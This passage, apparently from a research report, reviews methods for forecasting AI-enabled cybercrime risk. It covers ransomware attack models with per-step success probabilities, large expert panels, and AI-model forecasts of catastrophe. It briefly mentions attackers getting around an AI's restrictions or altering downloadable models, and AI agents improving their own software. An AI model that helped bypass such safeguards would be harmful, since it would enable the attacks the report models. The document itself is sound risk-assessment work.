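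The researchers next split each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It groups the methods into 14 "tactics", which are goals such as getting into a network or moving between machines. The researchers include a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They considered mapping every possible route through a typical network, but there was too little data and the mapping would have required far too many estimates.

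Each tactic either succeeds or fails, and experts estimate its chance of success assuming the previous one succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of these conditional probabilities. Attackers may use the same tactic many times in one attack, so the experts have to combine those uses in their heads and give a single probability.

The researchers set baseline values from police reports, security companies' data and past cases, mostly from before criminals made wide use of AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline model. For the AI scenarios, they considered more than 20 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each part of a model depends on one of these benchmarks.

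The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine accepted. They followed the IDEA protocol, described earlier, and superforecasters ran the discussion between rounds. Each scenario required 50 estimates per expert, so the experts worked on only one. For the others, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

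A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. A computer draws a random value for each part of the model from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. After many thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution of possible annual damage. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a PERT distribution, a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

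With bounds of 0 and 50 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 15. A higher upper bound therefore raises the expected damage even if the most likely value stays the same.

Each repetition uses only one expert's answers, which preserves any link between those answers. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% success rate, and another expects 30 gangs with a 15% rate. If every gang tries once, they predict 0.5 and 4.5 successes, an average of 2.5. Averaging the number of gangs and the success rates separately would give 20 × 10%, or 2.

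### Ransomware against small and medium firms

The human experts considered a scenario in which a gang of about ten people rents ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gang breaks in through a known flaw in a program exposed to the internet, steals the victim's data and encrypts its files. It then demands money to restore the files and keep the data private. The targets have 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in annual revenue.

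These are the baseline inputs, before any help from AI:

| Input | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
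| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Expected ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

Scouting for victims and preparing tools also count as steps, but the researchers assume they always succeed. Multiplying the nine percentages gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed about 128 times a year, and each success costs about $0.8 million:

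10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Recovery accounts for about four-fifths of the damage. Even if AI made the gangs much better at negotiating ransoms, that improvement would directly affect only the remaining fifth.

Some of the inputs rest on long chains of assumptions. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of ten people. They narrowed these to the 40% that target firms of this size, then to the 40% of those that both steal and encrypt data, and then to the 29% of those that break in through software flaws, which left about ten gangs. The damage would be about $410 million with 40 gangs, the top of the range, and $10 million with one.

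The estimate of how many attacks a gang attempts each year is partly circular, because it draws on an assumed success rate, which the model also estimates. The researchers estimated that a gang would have time for about 150 attempts a year, that reported successes implied about 350, and that bringing in one ransom a month would take 400. They settled on 200. But the second and third estimates assume a success rate of about 10%, while the rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, they would be roughly 550 and 625.

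As a check, the researchers calculated what the criminals would earn. Each gang would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. The ten gangs together would collect $21 million, which is plausible given the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reports victims paid worldwide in 2024. The check does not test the estimate of recovery costs, which are much larger than the ransoms.

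When the nine experts discussed how AI would change these inputs, some argued that it would create few new gangs. Joining an established ransomware operation requires money and a reputation as well as skill. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected gangs to make more attempts, because AI could save them time finding flaws and writing exploits, though more attacks would attract more attention from the police. The experts broadly agreed that an AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help a gang get in, while one able to solve the hardest could raise the gang's chance of getting in to nearly 100%.

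The experts' answers implied that total damage would rise steadily as AI solved harder tasks. The experts were also less certain about more capable AI, and possible very large losses had more influence on their estimates. In the simulation, the mean damage was higher than the damage in at least three quarters of the outcomes, so a minority of very damaging outcomes largely determined the mean.

### How modest gains multiply

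The simulated experts estimated the same ransomware scenario. The table compares the baseline with their most likely values for an AI that masters both benchmarks. It includes the five attack steps they estimated. The researchers left out steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed.

| Step | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 77% | 1.28 | 33% |
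| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 25% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 82% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 71% | 1.09 | 12% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 84% | 1.05 | 7% |

No step improves by as much as a third, but together the improvements roughly double the chance of success, from 6.4% to about 13%. The simulated experts also raised the most likely number of gangs from 10 to about 18 and the attempts per gang from 200 to 250, which makes 2.2 times as many attempts. With the cost of each attack unchanged, these increases bring the damage to about 4.6 times the baseline. This multiplication ignores the ranges around the estimates, so it does not reproduce the simulation's result.

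The last column shows the logarithm of each ratio divided by the sum of the logarithms for all five steps. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the shares add to 100%, apart from rounding. Murray and colleagues apply the same method to averages from the simulation to find which steps benefit most from AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps gives the wrong answer if experts overlook the links between the steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of all firms have weak defences. Each step succeeds 70% of the time at a weak firm and 30% of the time at a strong one, so the average is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The true rate is the average of 0.7⁵ and 0.3⁵, or 8.5%, because an attacker who succeeds at the first step is probably attacking a weak firm, where the later steps are also more likely to succeed.

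If AI adds ten percentage points to every step at both kinds of firm, multiplying the averages gives 7.8%, about 2.5 times the earlier figure. The true rate rises to 16.9%, only about twice its earlier value. In this case, ignoring the correlation understates the risk and overstates AI's proportional effect on it.

One way to solve this problem is to ask experts for the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Without AI, the correct answers would be 50%, 58%, 64%, 67% and 69%, and their product is 8.5%. But an expert would have to realise that each success makes it more likely that the firm is weak. An expert who answered 50% for every step would seem consistent but would underestimate the overall probability by a factor of nearly three.

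### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 do more expected damage than attackers without AI. Expected damage is higher still with an AI that masters both benchmarks. The 2025 AI increases expected damage most for phishing by amateurs. The increases show no clear pattern by attacker skill, so the models do not support a general claim that AI helps amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

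Murray and colleagues find that five tactics contribute most to the higher chance of success: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, moving between machines, and the final damage, such as encrypting files. In their summary, they highlight the first two and the last. However, the results vary a lot between scenarios, and in some the chance of getting in falls. The number of attempts per attacker is never the main reason for a change in risk.

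The models also compare small and large targets, since AI might let criminals take on better-defended victims. In the ransomware models, AI increases the number of gangs attacking smaller firms but barely changes the number attacking large ones. In the models of attacks on electricity companies, AI attracts relatively more attackers to the larger target, but successful attacks still increase more at the smaller one.

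The ranges around these results are very wide. For ransomware against smaller firms, the simulated experts' answers imply a 90% range for annual damage of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion with the AI of 2025, a factor of about 200. With an AI that masters both benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, which mostly overlaps the first. All four parts of the formula contribute to the uncertainty, so most of it would remain even with better data on any one of them.

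AI lowers the estimated risk in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that the tools of 2025 might slow or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the drop comes from how the experts set their ranges. In an invented example, the baseline has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, so its PERT mean is 23. A simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 5 to 20, and the mean falls by nearly half, to 12.

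The benchmarks may also be of limited use to experts in estimating some parts of an attack. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although the biggest increase is in phishing. The simulated experts based that increase on what they knew about AI writing personalised emails. In the ransomware model, the estimated outcome of negotiations depends on Cybench scores, mainly because some of the benchmark's puzzles involve cryptography.

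A real AI's results are also hard to translate into the scenarios. The researchers used an AI-assisted ranking of 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they had results for had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added up these ranks and concluded that the system was about as capable as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. Forecasters therefore had to imagine an AI whose mix of strengths differed from the real system's.

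### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts estimated much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large.

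If the simulated experts were equally cautious about the other eight scenarios, the models of those scenarios may understate the increase in risk. The comparison can't confirm this, because the human estimates may be too high and there is no real outcome to check either set of estimates against. The simulated experts' smaller disagreements don't make their estimates more reliable, because the same AI model played all five.

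Their answers were also sometimes inconsistent, occasionally predicting less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI on one part of the model.

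Another test checked whether human experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. Someone who knows that their view is unusual has reason to be less certain. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

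Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the models are better suited to comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

Critics of this approach have suggested describing a new AI model to experts in detail and asking them directly how much damage it would do. Experts can then consider anything that seems important, such as criminals rushing to copy a profitable attack or a government stepping in, whereas a fixed formula includes only the factors its designers chose.

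SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. With a broad question, two experts may give different answers because they imagine different attacks, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the effects of AI. The answers to narrow questions also show where the risk comes from, which a single total does not.

One critic objects that agreement on the narrow questions can be misleading. The critic argues that experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total damage must disagree about how the steps combine, and that the organisers' formula hides this. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement about total damage to different readings of the broad question, but accept that they have not tested this.

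Direct evidence that breaking questions down improves estimates is limited. The researchers cite a standard textbook on elicitation, which draws on supporting studies from 1988 to 1996. They acknowledge that these studies are old and may not apply to their kind of model. They also don't know whether any improvement in the separate answers remains after a formula combines them. The GovAI worm study used both approaches, but its risk model relied on the authors' own damage figures, so the gap between the two results does not show which approach was more accurate.

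The forecast's accuracy depends largely on whether errors in the separate estimates cancel out. If experts misjudge each of nine steps by about 10% in random directions, the typical error in the product is about 30%. If they put every step 10% too low, the product is 61% too low. Narrow questions therefore help most when experts' errors are unrelated, and can make the forecast worse when experts share a bias.

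Supporters also cite a study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, which estimated the probability of reactor accidents step by step. The study drew heavy criticism, and the commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But it had identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year followed such a pattern. A critic of the cyber models doubts the comparison because modelling can capture much more of the risk from a reactor than from a cyberattack. Criminals, unlike reactor parts, also change their behaviour when attacks become more profitable.

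The researchers would like to ask experts both kinds of question and use the broad answers to find flaws in the detailed model. If the two totals differed by a factor of ten, experts could identify the missing consideration that explained the gap. The researchers have not done this yet because they lacked time and money to pay experts.

### When defenders and attackers react

All nine models assume that defences stay the same while attackers adopt AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt it faster than defenders. The assumption is most reasonable just after a new AI appears. The GovAI risk model avoids some of the problem by stopping at the first major worm, but a year of ransomware includes many attacks, and the early ones give firms reason to improve their defences.

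The attack in the example above has a 13% success rate. If heavy losses in the first three months led firms to install updates much faster, the chance of getting in might fall from 77% to 40%. The success rate would then drop to about 7% for the rest of the year and average 8.5% over the full year. A model with fixed defences would keep it at 13%, overstating the number of successful attacks by more than half.

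Attackers can respond too. If AI doubles a gang's success rate, its ransom income also roughly doubles, which may attract new gangs. The experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of gangs, but the model doesn't link that number to profits. Adding such links would require more estimates, such as how many criminals would join for each extra $100,000 of income. The researchers worry that errors in these estimates could outweigh the benefit of including the links.

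Cybercrime also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The security company Sophos reports that the average cost of recovering from ransomware, across firms of all sizes, fell from about $2.8 million in 2024 to $1.5 million in 2025. If researchers later compared the model with real losses, a one-year change that large could hide a large effect of AI. Murray and colleagues expect to update their models constantly and retire some.

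### Adding a mitigation

To estimate the effect of a mitigation, researchers can change the inputs it affects and run the simulation again. For example, if better backup practices cut the chance of moving between machines from 65% to 50%, the expected damage falls by 23%, provided nothing else changes. A measure that cuts the chance of success at each of three steps by 20% would reduce the expected damage by almost half.

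Because the model multiplies its inputs, a 10% cut in any of them reduces the damage by 10%. A firm therefore cannot choose which defence to buy from the model alone. It also needs to know what each defence costs and how much it achieves. In their companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues describe an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measure how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. A defender could use that information to make the most resource-intensive steps harder.

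Safeguards on the AI itself require a new input. The current models assume that every attacker can use all of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its restrictions or by changing a downloadable model. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker obtains this access. The calculation has to keep the risk that exists without AI:

damage with safeguards = (1 − a) × baseline damage + a × damage with AI

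Here a is the probability of access. In a hypothetical case, AI raises annual ransomware damage from $102 million to $300 million, and safeguards reduce the probability of access to 20%. The expected damage is then about $142 million. Multiplying the whole $300 million by 20% would give $60 million, which is less than the baseline, because it wrongly discounts the damage criminals could already cause without AI.

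The 20% could mean that one gang in five gets around the safeguards each year, or that there is a one-in-five chance of someone publishing a method that every gang can use. The expected damage is the same, but the second case has a 20% chance of the full $300 million in damage. A policymaker worried about extreme losses would need to know which meaning was intended.

Each model also covers only one route of attack. In this one, ransomware gangs break in through software flaws, so faster updates would reduce the damage it predicts. But some gangs might respond by buying stolen passwords, and the model would not include the damage from those attacks. To estimate how much a mitigation reduces cybercrime as a whole, researchers would also have to model the routes attackers could switch to.

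## Large expert panels and broad scenarios

The worm survey and the attack models each drew on a few specialists' answers to narrow questions. Other studies have surveyed far more people about far more risks, with conditions that describe the state of the world instead of a test result. The largest are the MIT-led Delphi study and FRI's LEAP, which both published results in June 2026 or soon after. An earlier workshop run by the forecasting site Metaculus took a similar approach with about 20 people. These projects show how worried large groups of experts are and roughly how much they expect AI progress or policy to matter, but none gives the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack under a stated AI capability.

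### An expert panel on 24 risks

The 272 members of the Delphi panel each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their own database and from experts' recommendations, and 163 took part. The other 109 members came through professional networks or volunteered. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were in Europe or North America, and only nine worked for frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than other experts.

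The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The later forms came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easier to keep an answer than to change it, so stable answers are weak evidence that people reconsidered and still held the same view.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 of them, fewer than a third of the panel, rated "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030, and did so for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts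 to address risks from AI".

The mean probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. If the risk is the same every year, those figures correspond to about 4.6% and 2.5% a year. The 95% confidence interval for the 21% runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. It shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for errors they all share.

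The category also covers chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so a respondent could reach 21% by giving cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe and all the other weapons together about 1%, or the reverse. The 21% may not even be an upper limit on the cyber risk, because another category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", also includes hacking and scored 21.5%. An expert who imagined an AI system attacking a power grid without human direction would probably have counted it in that category.

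Combining the categories would not give a reliable overall probability. If all 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined probability, and they note that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

Some of the experts' comments also suggest that they did not all use the same threshold. The scale defined catastrophic financial loss as $100 billion or more, after pilot testers objected that some AI risks already cause over $10 billion of damage a year. But one expert, writing about cyberattacks, set the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year and argued that attacks involving AI already exceed it. Comments on fraud and false information use the same figure, though they may come from the same person. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is already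 happening every year should put its probability near 100%, and four such answers among 84 would account for almost five of the 21 percentage points.

The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one participant asked in a comment which level to choose for them. A worm that caused $50 billion in losses, five times as much as NotPetya, would fall in this gap, so experts who expected the same attack could have recorded it as either "severe" or "catastrophic".

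News coverage can easily obscure these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", and mentions the financial threshold only later. An attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would have counted as a catastrophe, and that is the more likely kind for cyberattacks.

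Weapons and cyberattacks were still the most common concern. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included this category. The ranking does not depend on the severity scale or on the judgement of the 84 specialists alone, so it is more reliable than the percentages that do.

### What the unspecified mitigations can show

The experts estimated that pragmatic, affordable mitigations would reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, or about 43%. The scenario does not specify any measures, so it is hard to conclude much more from this estimate.

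In their comments, the experts had very different ideas of what a pragmatic measure would be. For cyberattacks, one expert recommended ensuring that all sides have the capability, so that attackers and defenders are roughly balanced. This expert still expected attacks to cause catastrophic losses, but thought that societies could learn to recover from them, as people in earthquake zones learn to rebuild. Another, writing about disinformation and surveillance, had in mind access restrictions and transparency rules. These are nearly opposite advice for a developer deciding whether to release a model, yet answers based on either would go into the same kind of average.

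Estimated severity fell by similar amounts for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Affordable measures would probably not work about equally well against cyberattacks, job losses and pollution from data centres, so many respondents may have applied a general discount for "more effort" without thinking about particular policies. One respondent noticed that their estimate for overreliance on AI had shifted by about five percentage points, and wondered how much of the shift came from a preference for round numbers.

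The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most, in absolute terms, for some of the risks that started highest. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to fall. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also did not cover which measures would work, what they would cost or what side effects they might have.

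The business-as-usual scenario assumes that governments and companies take no new measures for five years. Few people would expect that, so the scenario is not a forecast of what they will do. Predicting the actual risk would also require the probability of each scenario and of the possibilities between them.

### LEAP's slow and rapid worlds

FRI's panel makes forecasts that assume a given pace of AI progress but no particular policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts. It attributes about half the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

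The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. That announcement came too late to affect the worm survey. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions about cybercrime and about catastrophes of different sizes. For many questions, they had to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the slow scenario AI remains an assistant, and in the rapid one it at least equals the best humans. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples of rapid progress: AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. An AI like this could presumably pass the GovAI test, but it would also change software defence, the economy and politics, so respondents have to consider all of these changes at once.

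The table gives the median expert's forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, with the ratio of the forecast for the rapid scenario to the forecast for the slow one. A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
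| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.2 |
| The same losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| The same losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The fivefold increase by 2100 compares the rapid scenario with the slow one. Comparing the rapid scenario with the experts' overall forecast would give a smaller ratio. In the panel's first report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%, and rapid progress raises it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. This calculation is rough because it combines averages and medians from different waves. The scenario probabilities also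 came from an unusual question, in which experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The eighth wave included a direct question about when the rapid scenario would arrive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Both optimists and pessimists attributed the higher risk to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

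FRI also asked about catastrophes of this size from any cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought that the main non-AI dangers would remain serious on their own. Part of this dispute is about causation. If a state used AI to plan a war, for example, respondents might disagree about whether to attribute the deaths to AI or to the war.

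### Cybercrime and smaller disasters

The loss forecasts are the only ones in the wave that concern cybercrime specifically. They are also easy to check, because the FBI publishes the figure every year. But the total depends on how many victims report their losses, and most respondents' reasons concerned fraud. They expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to deceive more people. Those who predicted high losses also thought old computer systems and human error would leave defenders at a disadvantage. A 52% increase in such losses by 2031 would be weak evidence about the chance of a worm.

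The median forecasts are also lower than the recent trend. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median expert expected growth of about 14% a year to 2031 with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast of $70 billion for the rapid scenario. The experts still gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in that scenario. They may have expected growth to slow as the total got larger, but they may also have paid too little attention to the trend.

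The forecasts for 2026 show how a condition about the future can change beliefs about the present. The experts answered nearly halfway through the year, yet their forecast for that year was $6 billion higher when they assumed rapid AI progress by 2030. They may have reasoned that a world on course for such advanced AI would already have more capable criminals. Some of the difference between the scenarios therefore reflects the kind of world the experts imagined rather than the effect of later AI progress.

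The wave's other relevant question was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

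Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of disaster than experts, but here theirs was higher. The low death threshold may explain this, since one crash of an AI-controlled aircraft could meet it. A cyberattack that killed nobody would have to cause $100 billion of damage to count. The 62% is therefore not the probability of a very costly cyberattack, even though cyberattacks were among the most common answers.

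### A workshop on four futures

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, held a two-day workshop on AI policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results. Participants included professional forecasters and experts on AI technology and policy, but on average only five or six answered each question.

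The organisers wrote four descriptions of the world in 2030. In one, society has chosen to stop at systems not much better than GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In another, an international body controls the only superintelligent AI. In the third, competing companies hand over more and more decisions to AI until the human population begins to fall. In the fourth, a secret project leads to human extinction. Participants used the descriptions to identify about 20 important developments and then answered conditional questions about those developments, but they did not forecast the effects of policies within each world.

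The most relevant questions concerned AI agents that improve their own software. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if governments did not restrict how AI systems access language models through an API, the interface that programs use to reach a model. The estimate was 67% with API restrictions and 60% with both those restrictions and a ban on publishing the most powerful models.

These figures suggest that API restrictions alone lower the risk by only about five percentage points, although they appear to achieve most of the reduction. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027 and both policies together a 5% chance, so the ban was also in force in five-sevenths of the cases with API restrictions. For the chance of self-improvement to average 67% across all these cases, it must be about 85% with API restrictions alone. The calculation is sensitive to rounding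 and treats the medians of a few people as if they came from one person, but it shows how a forecast conditional on one policy can include the effect of another that usually comes with it.

Participants also thought a disaster could change policy. They gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power for AI training by 2025 if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. Metaculus cautions against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

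### Disagreement about the world or about words

The three panels differ in who answered and what they had to assume, as well as in the size of the effects:

| Panel | Respondents | Assumption | Comparator | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Up to 84 AI risk experts | Pragmatic mitigations | No new mitigations | 21% falls to 12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP's AI experts | Rapid AI progress | Slow AI progress | 2% rises to 10% by 2100 |
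| Aldred | Five or six on average | API restrictions | No API restrictions | 90% falls to 67% |

Some of the widest gaps are clearly due to definitions, because they appear within a single panel. The Metaculus workshop gave a 2% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030, meaning one that killed more than a tenth of humanity. It gave an 80% chance of a moderate one by the same year, meaning a disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Similarly, LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller AI-driven event by 2050, but between a 1% and 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by then.

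Forecasts differ even when their definitions are close. The workshop's 2% forecast used almost the same threshold as LEAP's catastrophe question, for which the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The workshop's forecast covered about seven and a half years and LEAP's about four and a half. Adjusting for that lowers the workshop's figure to about 1.2%, which is still higher than LEAP's rapid-progress forecast. Saeri and colleagues also cite forecasting tournaments that used similarly extreme thresholds and produced estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. These gaps probably reflect different beliefs, though the forecasts were also made in different years.

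The Delphi study is more usefully compared with LEAP's smaller event, which is any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. LEAP respondents who assumed that this event would happen by 2050 gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives the median expert about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21% by late 2030 to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of 1 million deaths rather than 50. If both groups had the same beliefs and were considering single events, the Delphi figure should have been lower.

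The Delphi experts may have been thinking of harm that builds up over many separate crimes rather than single events. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a GovAI report, distinguishes this from the harm of one catastrophic attack, and the Delphi scale did not clearly exclude cumulative harm. Filling in the missing years of LEAP's loss forecasts with straight lines gives total losses of about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030 with slow AI progress, and about $240 billion with rapid progress. If AI accounted for around 60% of the first total or 42% of the second, its share would pass $100 billion without any single disaster, and these totals include only losses reported to the FBI. Unlike LEAP's question, the Delphi scale also counted intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy.

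The choice of average also matters. Suppose six of ten experts put the risk at 5%, two at 30% and two at 60%. Their mean is 21%, the same as the Delphi result, but their median is 5%. Other researchers could calculate the actual median from the published Delphi data and compare it with LEAP's. To find out how much of the remaining gap comes from different beliefs, they would have to ask both groups the same question about a single cyberattack.

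An earlier FRI study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggests that a large gap could remain even then. It brought together people who were sceptical and people who were concerned about existential catastrophe from AI, and each participant spent 25 to 100 hours on the discussion. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, but the median pair's forecasts for 2100 were still 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer, and one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

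## Forecasts made by AI models

Human panels can answer only a small share of the questions that a full set of conditional forecasts would require. SaferAI's human experts had time for one of nine attack scenarios, so an AI model stood in for them on the other eight. Panels are also slow. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, put a typical three-round Delphi study at three to four months, long enough for developers to release a more capable AI before the results appear. Models can repeat a whole set of forecasts every week. Astral Codex Ten notes that even covering all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors would cost only somewhat more. There is much better evidence that models' answers are reliable for ordinary questions than for conditional ones.

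### The AIRO dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains how the AIRO dashboard works. AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest ECI scores, with no more than one from each model family. FRI therefore chooses models for their general ability, without regard to their forecasting records. At the launch on 11 September 2026, two of the four were from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two were from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5).

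Each model does its own research, choosing what to search for on the web and which pages to read. It then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two. These were the medians on 10 September for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity:

| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
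|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The models' median forecast of 6% for 2050 is three times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave on a similar question. Opus 5's forecast was the lowest, at 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was the highest, at 7.5%. The middle two averaged 6% and neither exceeded 7.5%, so both were at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's.

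With so few forecasters, changing one can move the median a lot. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%. If a model that gave 2% replaced the one that gave 7%, the median could fall from 6% to 3.5% even though nothing in the world had changed. AIRO also reports each model's forecast separately, so readers can check for this. By 23 September the median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was below 5%, according to Harford, while the median for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. Such a drop could be due to news, a change of models or random variation between runs, and the medians alone don't show which.

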